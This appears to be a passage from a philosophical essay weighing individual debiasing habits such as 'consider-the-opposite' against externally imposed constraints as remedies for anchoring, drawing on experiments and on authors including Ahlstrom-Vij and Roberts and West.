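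The experiments on anchoring support much of this. People who read a warning applied it to others more than to themselves, which is the overconfidence that Ahlstrom-Vij describes. The consider-the-opposite results also offer less support for individual effort than they may seem to, because in each experiment someone else asked for the arguments. The German mechanics had years of experience and the car in front of them, and could easily think of objections to the price once the experimenter asked. Without the question, they showed an anchoring index of 0.47. They lacked a reason to start, and the friend who doubted the price supplied one, which is close to what Kenyon has in mind.

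The best argument for individual effort is that people can learn to ask the question themselves. Robert Roberts and Ryan West argue more broadly in *Natural Epistemic Defects and Corrective Virtues* (2015) that habits such as watching for one's own typical errors can partly make up for them. Such a habit does not require people to notice a bias when it happens. Someone who always lists two objections to a proposed price will do so even when they feel sure that the price has not affected them. People can also carry a habit from one setting to another, whereas a change to the task works only where somebody has made it. Morewedge and colleagues mention a similar criticism, that such changes tend to reduce a bias in one setting but not in others.

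The training results give this reply some support. Participants still showed less anchoring after 12 weeks, and the students with the Challenger case used their training without a prompt. But the anchoring study lacked an untrained group, and the Challenger study was about a different bias. No experiment described here shows people using consider-the-opposite against an anchor on their own, in a decision that matters to them. The researchers also paid participants to come to the training, so participants did not have to recognize that they needed it. Ahlstrom-Vij could say that people would fail to recognize this need.

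Ahlstrom-Vij's own proposal has a problem too, because whoever imposes a constraint has to know which numbers are harmful and may be as prone to anchoring as everyone else. The legislators who capped damages presumably did not intend to give juries a target. He accepts that a constraint is justified only if there is good reason to think it will leave some people better informed and nobody worse off. Hiding a random number from someone about to make an estimate easily meets that standard, but hiding a list price may not, because an agent who would have used the price sensibly is worse off without it.

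The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because people can impose constraints on themselves. A manager who knows that last year's ratings influence her can ask a colleague to hide them until she has written down this year's. Nobody overrules her, and the procedure works even if she can't notice the anchor's influence. But she has to accept in advance that she is as susceptible as other people, and research on the bias blind spot suggests that many people would not.
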